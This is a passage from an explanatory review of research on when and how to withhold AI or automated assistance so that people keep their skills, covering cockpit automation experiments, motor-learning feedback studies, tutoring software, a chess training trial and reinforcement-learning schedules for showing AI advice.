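In a follow-up, the researchers handed the task back twice, once in the second session and once in the third. Detection was better overall after the manual blocks than before the first one. The researchers inferred that repeated manual blocks could keep people attentive indefinitely, but two blocks are weak evidence for that. They also proposed that an organisation choose the lowest detection rate it could accept and hand the task back often enough to stay above it. This is one of the few explicit scheduling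 rules in this literature, but the researchers didn't test it.

Experienced pilots showed the effect too. Eight of them caught about 70% of engine faults by hand and about 55% of those that the software missed. Their attention fell less than that of the 12 non-pilots they were compared with. In another experiment, pilots who had a 10-minute manual block did better afterwards than pilots who had none.

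Giving manual work only to people who were doing badly worked about as well as giving it to everyone. Tailoring the schedule this way could save effort by leaving good monitors alone, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much. The average detection rate was 35%, so most people on the tailored schedule probably failed the standard and got the manual block anyway.

The experiment also doesn't show why the manual block helped. People may have refreshed their sense of what a fault looks like, or the change may have reminded them that the engine display mattered. No group rested or did a different task for those 10 minutes. If a break or a reminder would work equally well, a hospital could keep its doctors alert without turning the software off.

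*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported that varying the software's reliability also kept people attentive. Twenty-four people watched software that dealt with most engine faults and left them to catch the rest. For half of them, the software handled the same share of faults in every 10-minute block, either 88% or 56%. For the others, it alternated between those two levels. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the others stayed far below that. The number of failures does not seem to explain the result, because people with a constant 88% and a constant 56% did not differ significantly. When the software failed completely for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with the alternating version still caught more faults.

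Inconsistent failures kept participants alert in that experiment, which counts against Bainbridge's warning not to make a computer fail more often for that purpose. But the participants had no real aircraft to protect, and people need a good reason to tolerate an aid that sometimes performs much worse than it could. Openly withholding a recommendation may not make people as wary as inconsistent failures did.

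### The cost of switching

If people's performance suffers each time an aid goes off, a schedule with many short unaided periods could be worse than one with a few long ones. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) tested switches every 10 minutes, in a fuller report from the same series that is also titled *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four non-pilots did the same three cockpit tasks in four half-hour sessions. In each session, three groups of six did everything by hand for 10 minutes, had software handle one task for the next 10, and then did everything by hand again for the last 10. The software handled a different task for each group. A fourth group of six never had the software and did an unrelated task during the middle period.

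People did better on their remaining tasks while the software handled the third, though this benefit had mostly faded by the later sessions. When people took the task back, they did not perform significantly worse on it than in the first 10 minutes. Results from the group without software also gave no sign that improvement over the session had hidden a drop. However, people are unlikely to forget a task in 10 minutes, and with six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss.

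One explanation for the fall in detection in Poland was that switching between aided and unaided work might itself lower unaided performance. The cockpit experiment found no such effect, but doctors who alternate for months might still be affected. Participants in the experiment did lose track of what the software was doing. When asked afterwards about small irregularities in its work, they reported about half of those in the target-tracking task, 40% in the engine task and a quarter in the fuel task, which was the most complicated.

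Much faster switching did create difficulties. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, tested six pilots who averaged about 3,700 flying hours. For five minutes, the pilots alternated between tracking a target by hand and watching the software track it, switching every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Meanwhile, they managed the fuel and watched for warnings.

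The pilots tracked the target more accurately on the 15-second schedule than on the 60-second one because each short turn ended before their tracking got worse. On the longer schedules, it declined as the turn went on. When Scallen and colleagues compared only the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, the length of the cycle made no difference, so the short schedule had not helped the pilots take over more smoothly.

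The pilots also tended to report more mental effort and time pressure on the 15-second schedule, but with only six pilots, the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Three of the five who fully completed a questionnaire afterwards said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over. When the tracking was difficult, the pilots also tended to manage the fuel less well in the first 15 seconds after a switch. A switch can therefore hurt performance on a task that the person was already doing by hand, and an organisation that measures only the switched task would miss this effect. Scallen and colleagues recommend a minimum time between switches.

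Who decides when to switch may matter too. In another experiment in Morrison's volume, people could turn on tracking software for two minutes at a time whenever they liked, and did so between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session. In other sessions, the computer imposed a pattern that another participant had chosen, with a warning before each change. In preliminary results, performance was worse when there were more switches, but the loss was smaller when people chose the timing. People who were struggling may have asked for help more often when they had the choice, so the extra switches may not have caused their poor performance.

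These problems arise when someone has to take over in the middle of a task. A doctor who knows before an examination that the software will be off doesn't have to take over, because the whole examination is unaided. The experiments therefore give a hospital a reason not to turn the software on and off during a colonoscopy, but much less reason to worry about switching it between patients.

### From controls to decisions

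Most of these experiments tested software that steered, pumped or watched for faults. Recommendations call for judgment, and people may use them differently. Hilburn, who studied a decision aid that switched on and off as workload changed, noted that the earlier evidence on monitoring and manual skill generally came from control and monitoring tasks. Physiological measurements in Hilburn's study suggested that such switching could help manage mental workload, which is useful in heavy traffic, but they didn't measure how well people would decide after the aid was gone.

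A larger body of research has the same limitation. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined the results of experiments from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, meaning systems that shift work between a person and a machine as conditions change. These systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Many designers of adaptive systems want to give help when people are overloaded and remove it when they have time to spare, so the improvements may come from well-timed help. They don't show whether the unaided periods preserved any skill.

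Testing skill would require withholding recommendations on a fixed share of cases for several months and then giving everyone a retention test. No such trial seems to have been published in air traffic control, process control or baggage screening, though all three seem suited to one because people in these jobs make repeated decisions with the help of software.

Experienced workers would need to take part, because beginners probably forget faster. Volz's students lost 20 points within two weeks of learning to use the slide rule. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 airline pilots in a simulator. Eight had flown recently, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for one to two years. Unlike the students, the pilots away longest showed only a small decline in how often they gathered information, combined it and made estimates.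 Knowledge of how the automatic flight systems work and interact seemed more vulnerable, and time away did not explain all the differences between pilots. The comparison is loose, because these pilots had stopped flying their aircraft instead of continuing with an aid. Still, an interval that suits students who have just learned a calculation is probably much too short for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies.

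The experiments also tested too few schedules to show how benefits change with the withholding rate. Volz had one group whose schedule fell between always manual and manual only at the start and end. The engine experiments tried one 10-minute manual block and then two. No experiment compared withholding rates of, say, 10%, 20% and 40% in otherwise identical groups. Scallen and colleagues compared three schedules that varied how long each unaided turn lasted, but the software was off for half the time in all three.

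## What does learning research say about how much help to give?

Psychologists who study how people learn movements have compared many more schedules of help than aviation researchers have. For decades they have taught people to push a slide, swing a lever or putt a golf ball, and varied how often they told the learner how an attempt had gone. This feedback can be as simple as "your movement took 620 milliseconds". It comes after an attempt, whereas an AI recommendation usually comes before a decision, so the results don't carry over directly. But in both cases the worry is that people who always get help will do well while they have it and badly afterwards.

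### The guidance hypothesis

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out the guidance hypothesis in 1984. It holds that feedback steers learners towards the right movement, so people who get it after every attempt do best during practice. But they come to rely on it, and once it stops they do worse than people who practised with less feedback. Researchers look for this reversal effect with a retention test, given without feedback and preferably a day or more after practice.

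Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, suggest that learners who hear their score after every attempt fail to learn to notice their own errors, because they can ignore how the movement felt and sounded. A learner who gets no score for several attempts has to judge from those sensations, and so gets better at noticing errors. This matters to an army because soldiers may train with good feedback and then have to shoot through dust and smoke, where they can't easily see whether they have hit the target.

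Constant feedback may also lead people to correct too much. Nobody repeats a movement exactly, so a learner who hears that the last attempt was slightly slow may speed up when there was nothing to fix.

### Testing it with slides and levers

In two early experiments, everyone got ten pieces of feedback while practicing a movement. People who got feedback on only 10% of attempts therefore made 100 attempts, while people who got it every time made 10. The 10% group seemed to remember the movement better, but the extra practice could explain that result.

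Schmidt and Shapiro gave two groups of 16 students the same amount of practice. Each student made 102 attempts to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, aiming for exactly 550 milliseconds. One group heard their times after every attempt, the other after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the students who had heard their times less often tended to be more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The report's summary nevertheless lists better retention as a finding.

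A second experiment delayed feedback without removing any. Seventy-two students practised moving the slide in exactly one second, and saw a graph of their times after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15. During practice, the average bias was 22 milliseconds among students who saw the graph after every attempt and 52 among those who saw it after every 15. Ten minutes later, without the graph, the groups did about equally well. After two days the order had reversed, and the students who had seen the graph after every attempt were about twice as far off as those who had waited longest. (One sentence in the paper swaps these last figures, but its discussion makes the direction clear.) All the students eventually saw all their times, so the long waits must have helped in some way other than by reducing feedback, perhaps by making students judge each attempt for themselves.

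The best-known support for the guidance hypothesis comes from Winstein and Schmidt's *Reduced frequency of knowledge of results enhances motor skill learning* (1990), which used a harder task, learning to move a lever in a set pattern. Its three experiments compared feedback on every attempt with a reduced rate. In the first, reducing the feedback brought no benefit. In the next two, the researchers faded the feedback, and the people who had practised this way did better on the retention test. A 2007 meta-analysis by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, put the advantage at 0.67 standard deviations, which is between moderate (0.5) and large (0.8) by the usual rule of thumb.

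The experiment without fading found no effect, but that is only weak evidence that fading helps, because different people took part in each experiment. A better test would give two groups the same amount of feedback but spread it differently. Chen's University of Georgia thesis, *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, compared fading with evenly spread feedback on a task in which people timed a response to a changing stimulus. The best schedule for retention gave feedback on 30% of attempts, spread evenly. Marschall and colleagues also list a 1993 experiment on fading, by Dunham and Mueller, among those that failed to support the guidance hypothesis. Fading has had some good results, but there is little evidence that the gradual reduction itself helps.

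### Help that arrives before the mistake

Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared feedback with physical guidance as people practised moving to a target. Some people learned afterwards how accurate they had been, while others had their movements physically guided, which left little room for error. In each group, some people got help at a high rate throughout, and others got it less often as practice went on (a faded schedule).

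People who had received frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test. On a transfer test, which checks whether a skill carries over to changed conditions, the two groups that had received frequent help were the least accurate.

Physical guidance resembles an AI recommendation more closely than feedback does. A learner who gets feedback every time still has to produce each movement alone and can still get it wrong. Physical guidance steers the learner's hand to the target, taking over part of that work, much as a mark on a colonoscopy screen takes over part of the search. If frequent guidance does more harm than frequent feedback, research on feedback may understate the risk of showing a recommendation every time. However, the experiment was small, and physical guidance leaves a learner even less to do than a mark leaves a doctor, who must still decide whether to believe it.

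### When more help was better

Moving a lever is simple compared with most jobs, so Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, used a ski simulator, on which people make side-to-side slalom movements. In a preliminary experiment, they had found that experts push relatively late in each swing. They then trained 27 people for two days. One group got feedback on the timing of its push on every attempt, another got it on half the attempts, and a control group got none. On the third day, everyone used the simulator without feedback. The group that had received feedback on every attempt pushed later than the control group, as experts do, and the half-feedback group was in between.

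This is the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts. It also counts against the idea that earlier help is always worse, because the skiers got their feedback during the movement rather than after it. The live marks of detection software are similar in timing, although the skiers' feedback described what they were doing and did not supply an answer. Wulf and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback suits complex skills at least until the learner reaches a certain level. With about nine people in each group, the order of the groups is only suggestive.

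Guadagnoli and Lee later built a general account of this kind of result, the challenge point framework. They argue that the best amount of feedback depends on how difficult the task is for the learner. Someone who can barely manage a task needs feedback on most attempts, while someone who finds it easy learns more by working without it. The idea is plausible, but difficulty is hard to measure in advance, so a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by calling the task easy or hard.

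A golf experiment found neither pattern. In *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020), 56 people practised putting without seeing where the ball went. Half of them got feedback on its exact position after every putt. The rest got it after half their putts, less often as practice went on. A day later, everyone putted without this feedback. The results did not support the guidance hypothesis.

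### What the combined results show

Marschall and colleagues pooled 40 studies to test for the reversal effect. During practice, people with reduced feedback performed 0.21 standard deviations worse than people who always got it. On tests at least a day later, they performed 0.22 standard deviations better. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it is weak. A difference of 0.22 means that the average person with reduced feedback did better than about 59% of the people with full feedback, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

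Even this estimate may be too high, because studies that find no effect often don't report the numbers a meta-analysis needs. Marschall and colleagues had to leave out 44 studies for this reason. Among studies with tests at least a day later, 15 of the 25 they included supported the hypothesis, compared with 4 of the 23 they left out. They also calculated that three more studies with no effect would pull the average below 0.2, though mainly because it is already only 0.22. By a rough calculation, the average would fall to about 0.12 if the 19 excluded studies that didn't support the hypothesis had all found exactly zero and counted equally with the 25 included.

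They give an example of how a weak result can become an accepted one. In 1989, Wulf and Schmidt compared feedback on every attempt with feedback on two-thirds of attempts and reported 23 results. Six were statistically significant, and only one of those matched the reversal effect, yet Wulf and Schmidt treated it as general support in their discussion.

The effect also varied across kinds of study. In simple laboratory tasks, people with reduced feedback did 0.38 standard deviations better after a day or more, but there was no consistent pattern for sports. The effect was strongest after more than 90 practice attempts (0.55 standard deviations), which fits the idea that reliance takes time to develop. It was also clearer in poorly designed studies than in well-designed ones, so it may partly reflect flawed methods. Marschall and colleagues warn that some of these subgroups contain very few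 studies.

*Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2022) screened 1,662 articles and analysed 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reduced feedback had no significant effect during practice, immediately afterwards or after a delay. An earlier analysis based on fewer studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, had estimated a benefit of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on later ones. The estimate for later tests is almost the same as the one from 2007, but the difference between the immediate and later estimates could easily be chance.

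McKay and colleagues found that the studies were far too small to tell whether feedback frequency makes a difference. An experiment needs about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22 standard deviations, but the comparisons in their analysis averaged about 30 people in total. Studies this small produce a significant result only when the measured difference is large, so if journals prefer significant results, the published literature will exaggerate the effect.

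The same thing seems to have happened with a related idea, that people learn movements better if they control part of their practice, such as when they get feedback. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) found strong signs that statistically significant results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they estimated the benefit at about 0.11 standard deviations and concluded that it is not yet distinguishable from zero. This is a reason not to assume that letting doctors choose when to see a recommendation will help them learn.

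### The assistance dilemma

Teachers have to decide, both before and after a student acts, whether to explain a complete solution, offer a hint or let the student struggle. In 2007 Koedinger and Aleven, who study software that tutors students through problems step by step, named this the assistance dilemma. A student who gets too much help may never have to think, while one who gets too little may waste time or practise mistakes. Koedinger and Aleven called finding the right balance a fundamental open problem in the science of teaching.

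Experiments with tutoring software have often favoured a moderate amount of help. In three studies of chemistry students, those who also studied worked examples, which show each step of a solution, learned more efficiently than those who only solved problems with the software's help. The researchers took this and earlier results to mean that a moderate amount of help works better than either more or less, but they said they lacked a theory that could predict which combination would work best. Without such a theory, the moderate amount can be identified only by comparing options, so these findings don't show whether a hospital should switch its software off for one patient in five or one in two.

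Educational psychologists generally expect beginners to need more help than advanced learners. A beginner who gets no guidance on a problem spends most of their effort looking for any method that works, and may have little attention left for learning the right one. Someone who already knows the method learns more from using it than from reading it again. This is the main argument for fading, which means reducing help as people learn, and it is stronger than the argument from the feedback experiments.

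Evidence from tutoring software doesn't fit the theory neatly. In another chemistry experiment, students who had done well on a pretest learned more about the underlying concepts with a tutor than equally strong students did in the other two conditions. The researchers suspected that strong students were good at deciding when to use the available help. So people who know more don't always need help taken away, provided they can ignore it when they don't need it. In a later experiment, researchers expected some kinds of learning material to suit weaker students and others to suit stronger ones, but found no such difference.

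If strong students know when to ask for help, weaker ones may need someone else to decide for them. Researchers built a tutor for logic problems that predicted when a student was likely to need help and gave a hint without waiting for a request. On a later test, students who had received these hints wrote shorter proofs in less time than students who had used the ordinary version of the tutor. The hints left students to solve the problem themselves. The difference between hints and answers also mattered in the fraction experiments, where people who asked for hints later did better than those who asked for answers.

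### From lessons to AI recommendations

The meta-analyses found little difference between full and reduced feedback, but that doesn't mean constant AI recommendations are harmless. Learners who get feedback still make the attempt themselves, whereas a recommendation can replace it. The experiment on physical guidance and the results of people who copied answers from an AI both suggest that replacing the attempt is the more serious problem for beginners. But both involve frequent help, and neither shows how many unaided attempts would prevent the harm.

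Withholding a recommendation makes the doctor search alone, as intended, but also removes a source of information about whether the search succeeded. Learning research gives little reason to think that practice works well without any feedback. The ski-simulator group that never got feedback came last, and the students in the flight-planning experiment kept making errors that nobody had pointed out. A hospital could avoid this by later showing the doctor a recording of the examination with what the software would have marked.

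The doctor probably doesn't need that information after every unaided patient. Marschall and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that feedback isn't needed after every practice attempt. Results from the students who waited for 15 attempts to see a graph of their times suggest that a doctor might do as well, or better, with a review at the end of the day. This support is weaker than it sounds, because studies too small to detect a benefit from less feedback could also have missed some harm.

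A larger difficulty is that making a diagnosis differs from learning a movement. Schmidt and Shapiro's explanation depends on learners being able to sense their own errors. Someone who pushes a slide too slowly has some sense of the mistake, but a doctor who overlooks a flat growth feels nothing, because the bowel wall looked normal. Unaided practice could therefore teach a doctor to search more carefully but might do little to reveal what the doctor habitually misses. The learner with the slide also aims at the same target a hundred times, while every patient is different. Reading medical images is more like the complex skills for which full feedback looked best than the laboratory tasks in which the reversal effect appeared.

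These experiments also provide little evidence about experienced workers, because participants learned something new and were tested within days. The results are relevant to trainees who have had detection software from the start, but they can't show whether an experienced doctor loses skill.

One idea from this research might still apply to experts. Marschall and colleagues suggest that feedback can become part of the task, so that taking it away disrupts people who are used to having it. People who practised with less feedback are already used to working without it. The disruption could be brief, in which case it wouldn't show how much anyone had learned. If the same is true of AI, a test immediately after someone loses the software will exaggerate the lasting harm. Hospitals would also have a reason to schedule some unaided work even if it preserved no skill, because their doctors would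 be less disrupted when the software failed.

Tutoring research supports giving trainees a lot of help early and reducing it as they improve. The early help in these studies consisted of worked examples, hints and step-by-step tutoring, all of which show the student how to reach an answer, while a bare AI recommendation gives only the answer. The research therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the proposal that hospitals keep AI away from trainees until they have basic competence. A hospital could keep the software off at first while a supervisor explains how to search each fold of the bowel, and the trainee would still get plenty of help.

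## On which cases, and for whom, should it be withheld?

A hospital that switches off its polyp-detection software for one patient in five could spread the unaided examinations evenly across its staff or give most of them to trainees. It could also mostly choose patients whose bowels are easy to examine. These choices affect what practice the doctors get and what risks the patients face. Researchers have hardly compared them directly, but they have studied the effects of letting people decide when to get help and of having software decide for them.

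### A help button for chess players

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani followed 216 chess-club members through 12 weeks of training on a computer. All had trained for at least a year. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that about half were 18 or younger and that they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

The players practised against a chess engine set to their level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the software told every player at important moments that there was a best move to find, but not what it was. After the player moved, it either confirmed the choice or revealed and explained the move they had missed. One group, chosen at random, could also press a button to see the best move whenever they wanted.

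*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that after 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Hamsa Bastani writes in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* that the difference was still there weeks after the training ended. Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part, though people who sign up for three months of training may already be keener.

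Players who had the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They did better in training games at first, but players without it eventually caught up. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made training less rewarding. Playing fewer games could explain part of the loss. If improvement is proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, which leaves another 19 points of the loss unexplained.

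Poulidis and his colleagues traced the loss to help on positions that were hard but within the player's ability. Asking for the answer to an easy position, or to one far too hard for the player, did little harm. This makes sense, because a player learns little from finding an obvious move and is unlikely to find a very difficult one however long they try. But this finding is less secure than the comparison between the two groups, because the players chose when to ask for help, and someone who asks on a manageable position may already be losing interest in the training.

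The experiment tested who controls the help and did not compare withholding rates. It also did not isolate the effect of control, because players without the button never saw the best move before making their own. The two groups therefore differed in what help they could get as well as in who chose the moment. The players' poor timing may explain the result, or seeing many answers may itself be harmful. A third group of players could have separated these explanations if the software had chosen when to show them just as many best moves.

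### Leaving the choice to the user

Instead of setting a schedule, a hospital could let each doctor turn the AI's recommendations on and off. The chess players' experience suggests this would be risky even with doctors who want to keep their skills. The players knew that pressing the button for tips too often would hurt their learning, but they pressed it more and more anyway. When researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those with the button chose no tips at all.

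Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost less from having the button, but even they learned less than similar players without it, and skill at chess didn't reduce the loss. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its best doctors can ration their own use of the software.

People may also ask for help on the wrong cases. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert) examines 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after succeeding than after failing, even though feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse. Because the players chose when to get feedback, their other habits may account for some of this. But the studies of movement learning also gave little reason to expect people to learn more when they control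 their own practice.

Some people seldom ask for help. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recruited people online to make simple health decisions, and sometimes offered a button that revealed an AI's suggestion. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, pressed it 52% of the time. The others pressed it 21% of the time, perhaps because they didn't care enough to look. If doctors use such a button the same way, how often each one works without the AI's suggestion will depend on temperament, whether or not that doctor needs the practice.

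### A schedule learned from data

Buçinca and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether software could learn when to help. In their task, participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. One of these fictional people was Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who is obese and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. An exercise expert had chosen the right set for each fictional person in advance.

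The researchers first collected answers from 142 people while varying the help at random. They used five facts to describe the situation at each question, called the state. The first two were which of four considerations decided the question (for example, safety or the person's goal) and whether the AI's suggestion was right. The other three were the participant's need for cognition, their score so far on questions of that type, and their score on three unaided questions at the start. The first fact had four possible values and the others had two each, which gives 64 states.

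In each state, the software could take one of four actions. It could give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or offer a button that revealed both. It learned from a reward:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the person later answers a question of the same type correctly without help and 0 if not. The number λ sets how much the later answer counts, from λ = 0 (only the current answer counts) to λ = 1 (only the later answer counts).

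The software kept a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action *a* in every state *s*. It went through the recorded answers repeatedly and updated the table with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the outcome, which includes the reward and the value of the best action in the next state, s′, and the current estimate. The number α sets how much each answer changes the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The researchers set γ to 0 when the goal was accuracy, so the software ignored everything after the current question, and to 0.99 when the goal was learning. The finished table gives a policy, a rule that picks the action with the highest value in each state.

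The accuracy policy usually showed help when the AI was right and often withheld it when the AI was wrong. The learning policy withheld help less often, and did so regardless of whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues take this to mean that any information teaches people more than none. That would weaken the case for withholding recommendations to build skill, but the result may reflect the design of the task. The explanations contained true facts about exercise even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants who got no help had nothing to learn from, because they received feedback on their performance only at the end of the study. People might learn more from unaided decisions if they could check them against the right answer.

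The researchers then tested the policies on new participants, in one experiment with 316 people and another with 964. In both, people answered some questions unaided, then a series with help, then more unaided.

| | First experiment (316 people) | Second experiment (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy compared with always recommending | Better for people high and low in need for cognition | Better for people high and low in need for cognition |
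| Later unaided accuracy: learning policy compared with accuracy policy | Better only for people low in need for cognition | No clear difference |
| Later unaided accuracy: learning policy compared with always recommending | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The accuracy policy worked reliably, but it depended on the researchers labelling each suggestion as right or wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since no deployed system has such labels. Harvard's engineering school describes the software as accounting for how confident the AI is, which makes the experiment sound closer to practical use than it was. Because there were only two options, the software could have used the labels to score 100% without a person. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition scored 75% with the accuracy policy, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. So people do better when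 software withholds wrong suggestions, but the experiment doesn't show how often a real system would identify them.

The learning result is much weaker, because it appeared in only one of two groups in the smaller experiment and did not appear in the larger one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people in the larger experiment had less chance to learn because they answered 15 questions with help instead of 21. The result in the smaller experiment may also have been due to chance. Even in that experiment, people who had the learning policy did no better on the later questions than people who always saw a recommendation.

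The software may not have had enough data to learn what teaches people. In the part of the study where help was possible, the 142 people answered 24 questions each, or about 3,400 in total. That is an average of only about 13 answers for each of the 256 combinations of state and action. The learning reward was also noisy because it depended on a single later question, which a person could guess correctly half the time. A large hospital could collect more data but might have to wait months to see whether a doctor's unaided performance had changed.

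### Practising where help makes the most difference

Another approach estimates which situations a person is ready to learn from. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tested this with people learning to drive in a simulator while software shared control of the car. They define a situation's learnability as the score a driver can expect with help minus the score the same driver can expect alone. A driver gains nothing from help on a bend they already handle well, or on one where they would crash even with help. The difference is largest when the driver can manage with help but not yet without it.

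The software plans several possible routes ahead and chooses the one with the best combination of estimated learnability and driving performance, weighted equally. It also reduces its share of control as estimated learnability rises, so that drivers can feel the effect of their own steering. Standard shared control instead gives the software a fixed share, which was 80% in these experiments.

The researchers ran one experiment on racing and one on parallel parking, each with 30 people. Everyone first drove alone, then practised with the new method, with standard shared control, or with no help, and then drove alone again. In racing, people who practised with the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who had standard shared control. In parking, the advantage was more than sevenfold from an unfamiliar starting angle, but less clear from a familiar one. Such ratios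 can be large just because the other group barely improved.

The comparison with unaided practice is more useful for deciding whether to withhold help. The researchers told racers to improve their lap times, and those who practised entirely alone improved more than those who used the new method. Those who used the new method drove more smoothly and more like an expert, and had fewer than half as many collisions during practice. But collisions in a simulator do no damage, so a learner who mainly wants to be fast would do better to practise alone, unless the collisions teach bad habits.

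These results are provisional because each group had ten people and there were only two to four practice runs. All testing took place within the same session, so nobody knows how much of the improvement lasted.

The definition of learnability implies that the best situations for learning are those where help improves the result most, so withholding help there during live work does the most immediate damage. For a doctor who uses polyp-detection software, these would be the patients whose polyps the doctor would find with the software but miss without it. A hospital can't deliberately withhold help from those patients, but it can use recordings of their examinations for training.

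### How much people think for themselves

The chess players with the button may have learned less because they asked for many answers, or because they stopped thinking before they asked. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in which two groups could ask an AI for help and a third could not, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

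The group with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as the group with expensive help, and improved less than the group without AI. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, although Wu and colleagues describe the first as significant. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had cheap help earlier took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

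Wu and colleagues then calculated the share of time each person spent on each puzzle before first asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, after adjustment for their starting ability. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. The number of requests for help made no detectable difference.

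If this is right, a hospital should care more about whether doctors examine a case themselves before seeing a recommendation than about how often they see one. But the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the effect of independent work runs from 0.002 to 0.246 on the researchers' scale, so it only just excludes zero. The interval for the effect of the number of requests runs from −0.122 to 0.124. The intervals overlap so much that the two effects could be similar in size.

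The measure also blurs the distinction. Someone who never asked for help counts as having worked independently for 100% of the time. That was true of 75 of the 124 participants: the 42 who had no AI and 33 of the 82 who could have asked. Much of the comparison is therefore between people who used the AI and people who didn't, and only the other 49 provide evidence on whether it matters when someone asks. Motivation may also lead people both to think longer and to learn more. Judging the AI's advice is another way a doctor might keep thinking while getting help, but nobody had to do that here because the AI was always right.

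### Beginners and experts

Tutoring research favours giving beginners the most help, but the worry that they will never develop skills of their own ("never skilling") is a reason to keep AI away from them. A trial with patent lawyers gives that worry some support. David Autor and colleagues gave some lawyers an AI drafting tool and compared them with lawyers who worked without it. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers would draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, then do both again three months later. Raters would judge the work without knowing who had used AI.

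The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that 133 lawyers at 11 firms took part in the study. When the researchers later removed the AI, senior lawyers who had used it did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who had not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but were more likely than juniors who had worked without it to score either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues read this as a sign that the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced learning for others.

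Months of AI use seem to have built senior lawyers' skill, so withholding AI to make them practice could have been counterproductive. If some juniors learned faster with AI and others learned less, a single rule for all juniors would be a mistake. Their firms would need to test them without AI to find out which juniors it helped.

Yao's own study also suggests that such a test can separate people better than seniority does. It follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, an open programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for a practice style that AI might produce: more problems solved on the first try and fewer quick attempts to fix errors. Among ordinary users, those who practised more in this style after ChatGPT appeared gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among people who had reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due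 to chance.

One explanation is that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice for them. Those who remain may use AI but still do the thinking themselves. But Yao had no direct record of AI use, and skilled or careful programmers make fewer failed attempts even without AI. The study can't show that AI caused the slower progress, or that elite programmers were unaffected by it.

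In the chess experiment, by contrast, the button harmed stronger players as much as weaker ones. The two sets of results may not conflict. A strong club player is still far weaker than a chess engine and has no reason to question its move, while a senior patent lawyer has to decide whether an AI draft is any good. If so, experience protects people only when it enables them to judge the AI's answer.

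Experienced people may also lose less when an organisation withholds recommendations. Yao cites an advertising study in which AI drafts made experts' adverts worse. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with the software than without it, so switching it off would have done their patients little harm. But those doctors didn't lose skill either, so there was less reason to switch it off. The case for withholding is stronger when an experienced person does better with the aid but has become worse at working without it than they were before they used it. An unaided test can also identify such people.

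### Matching cases to people

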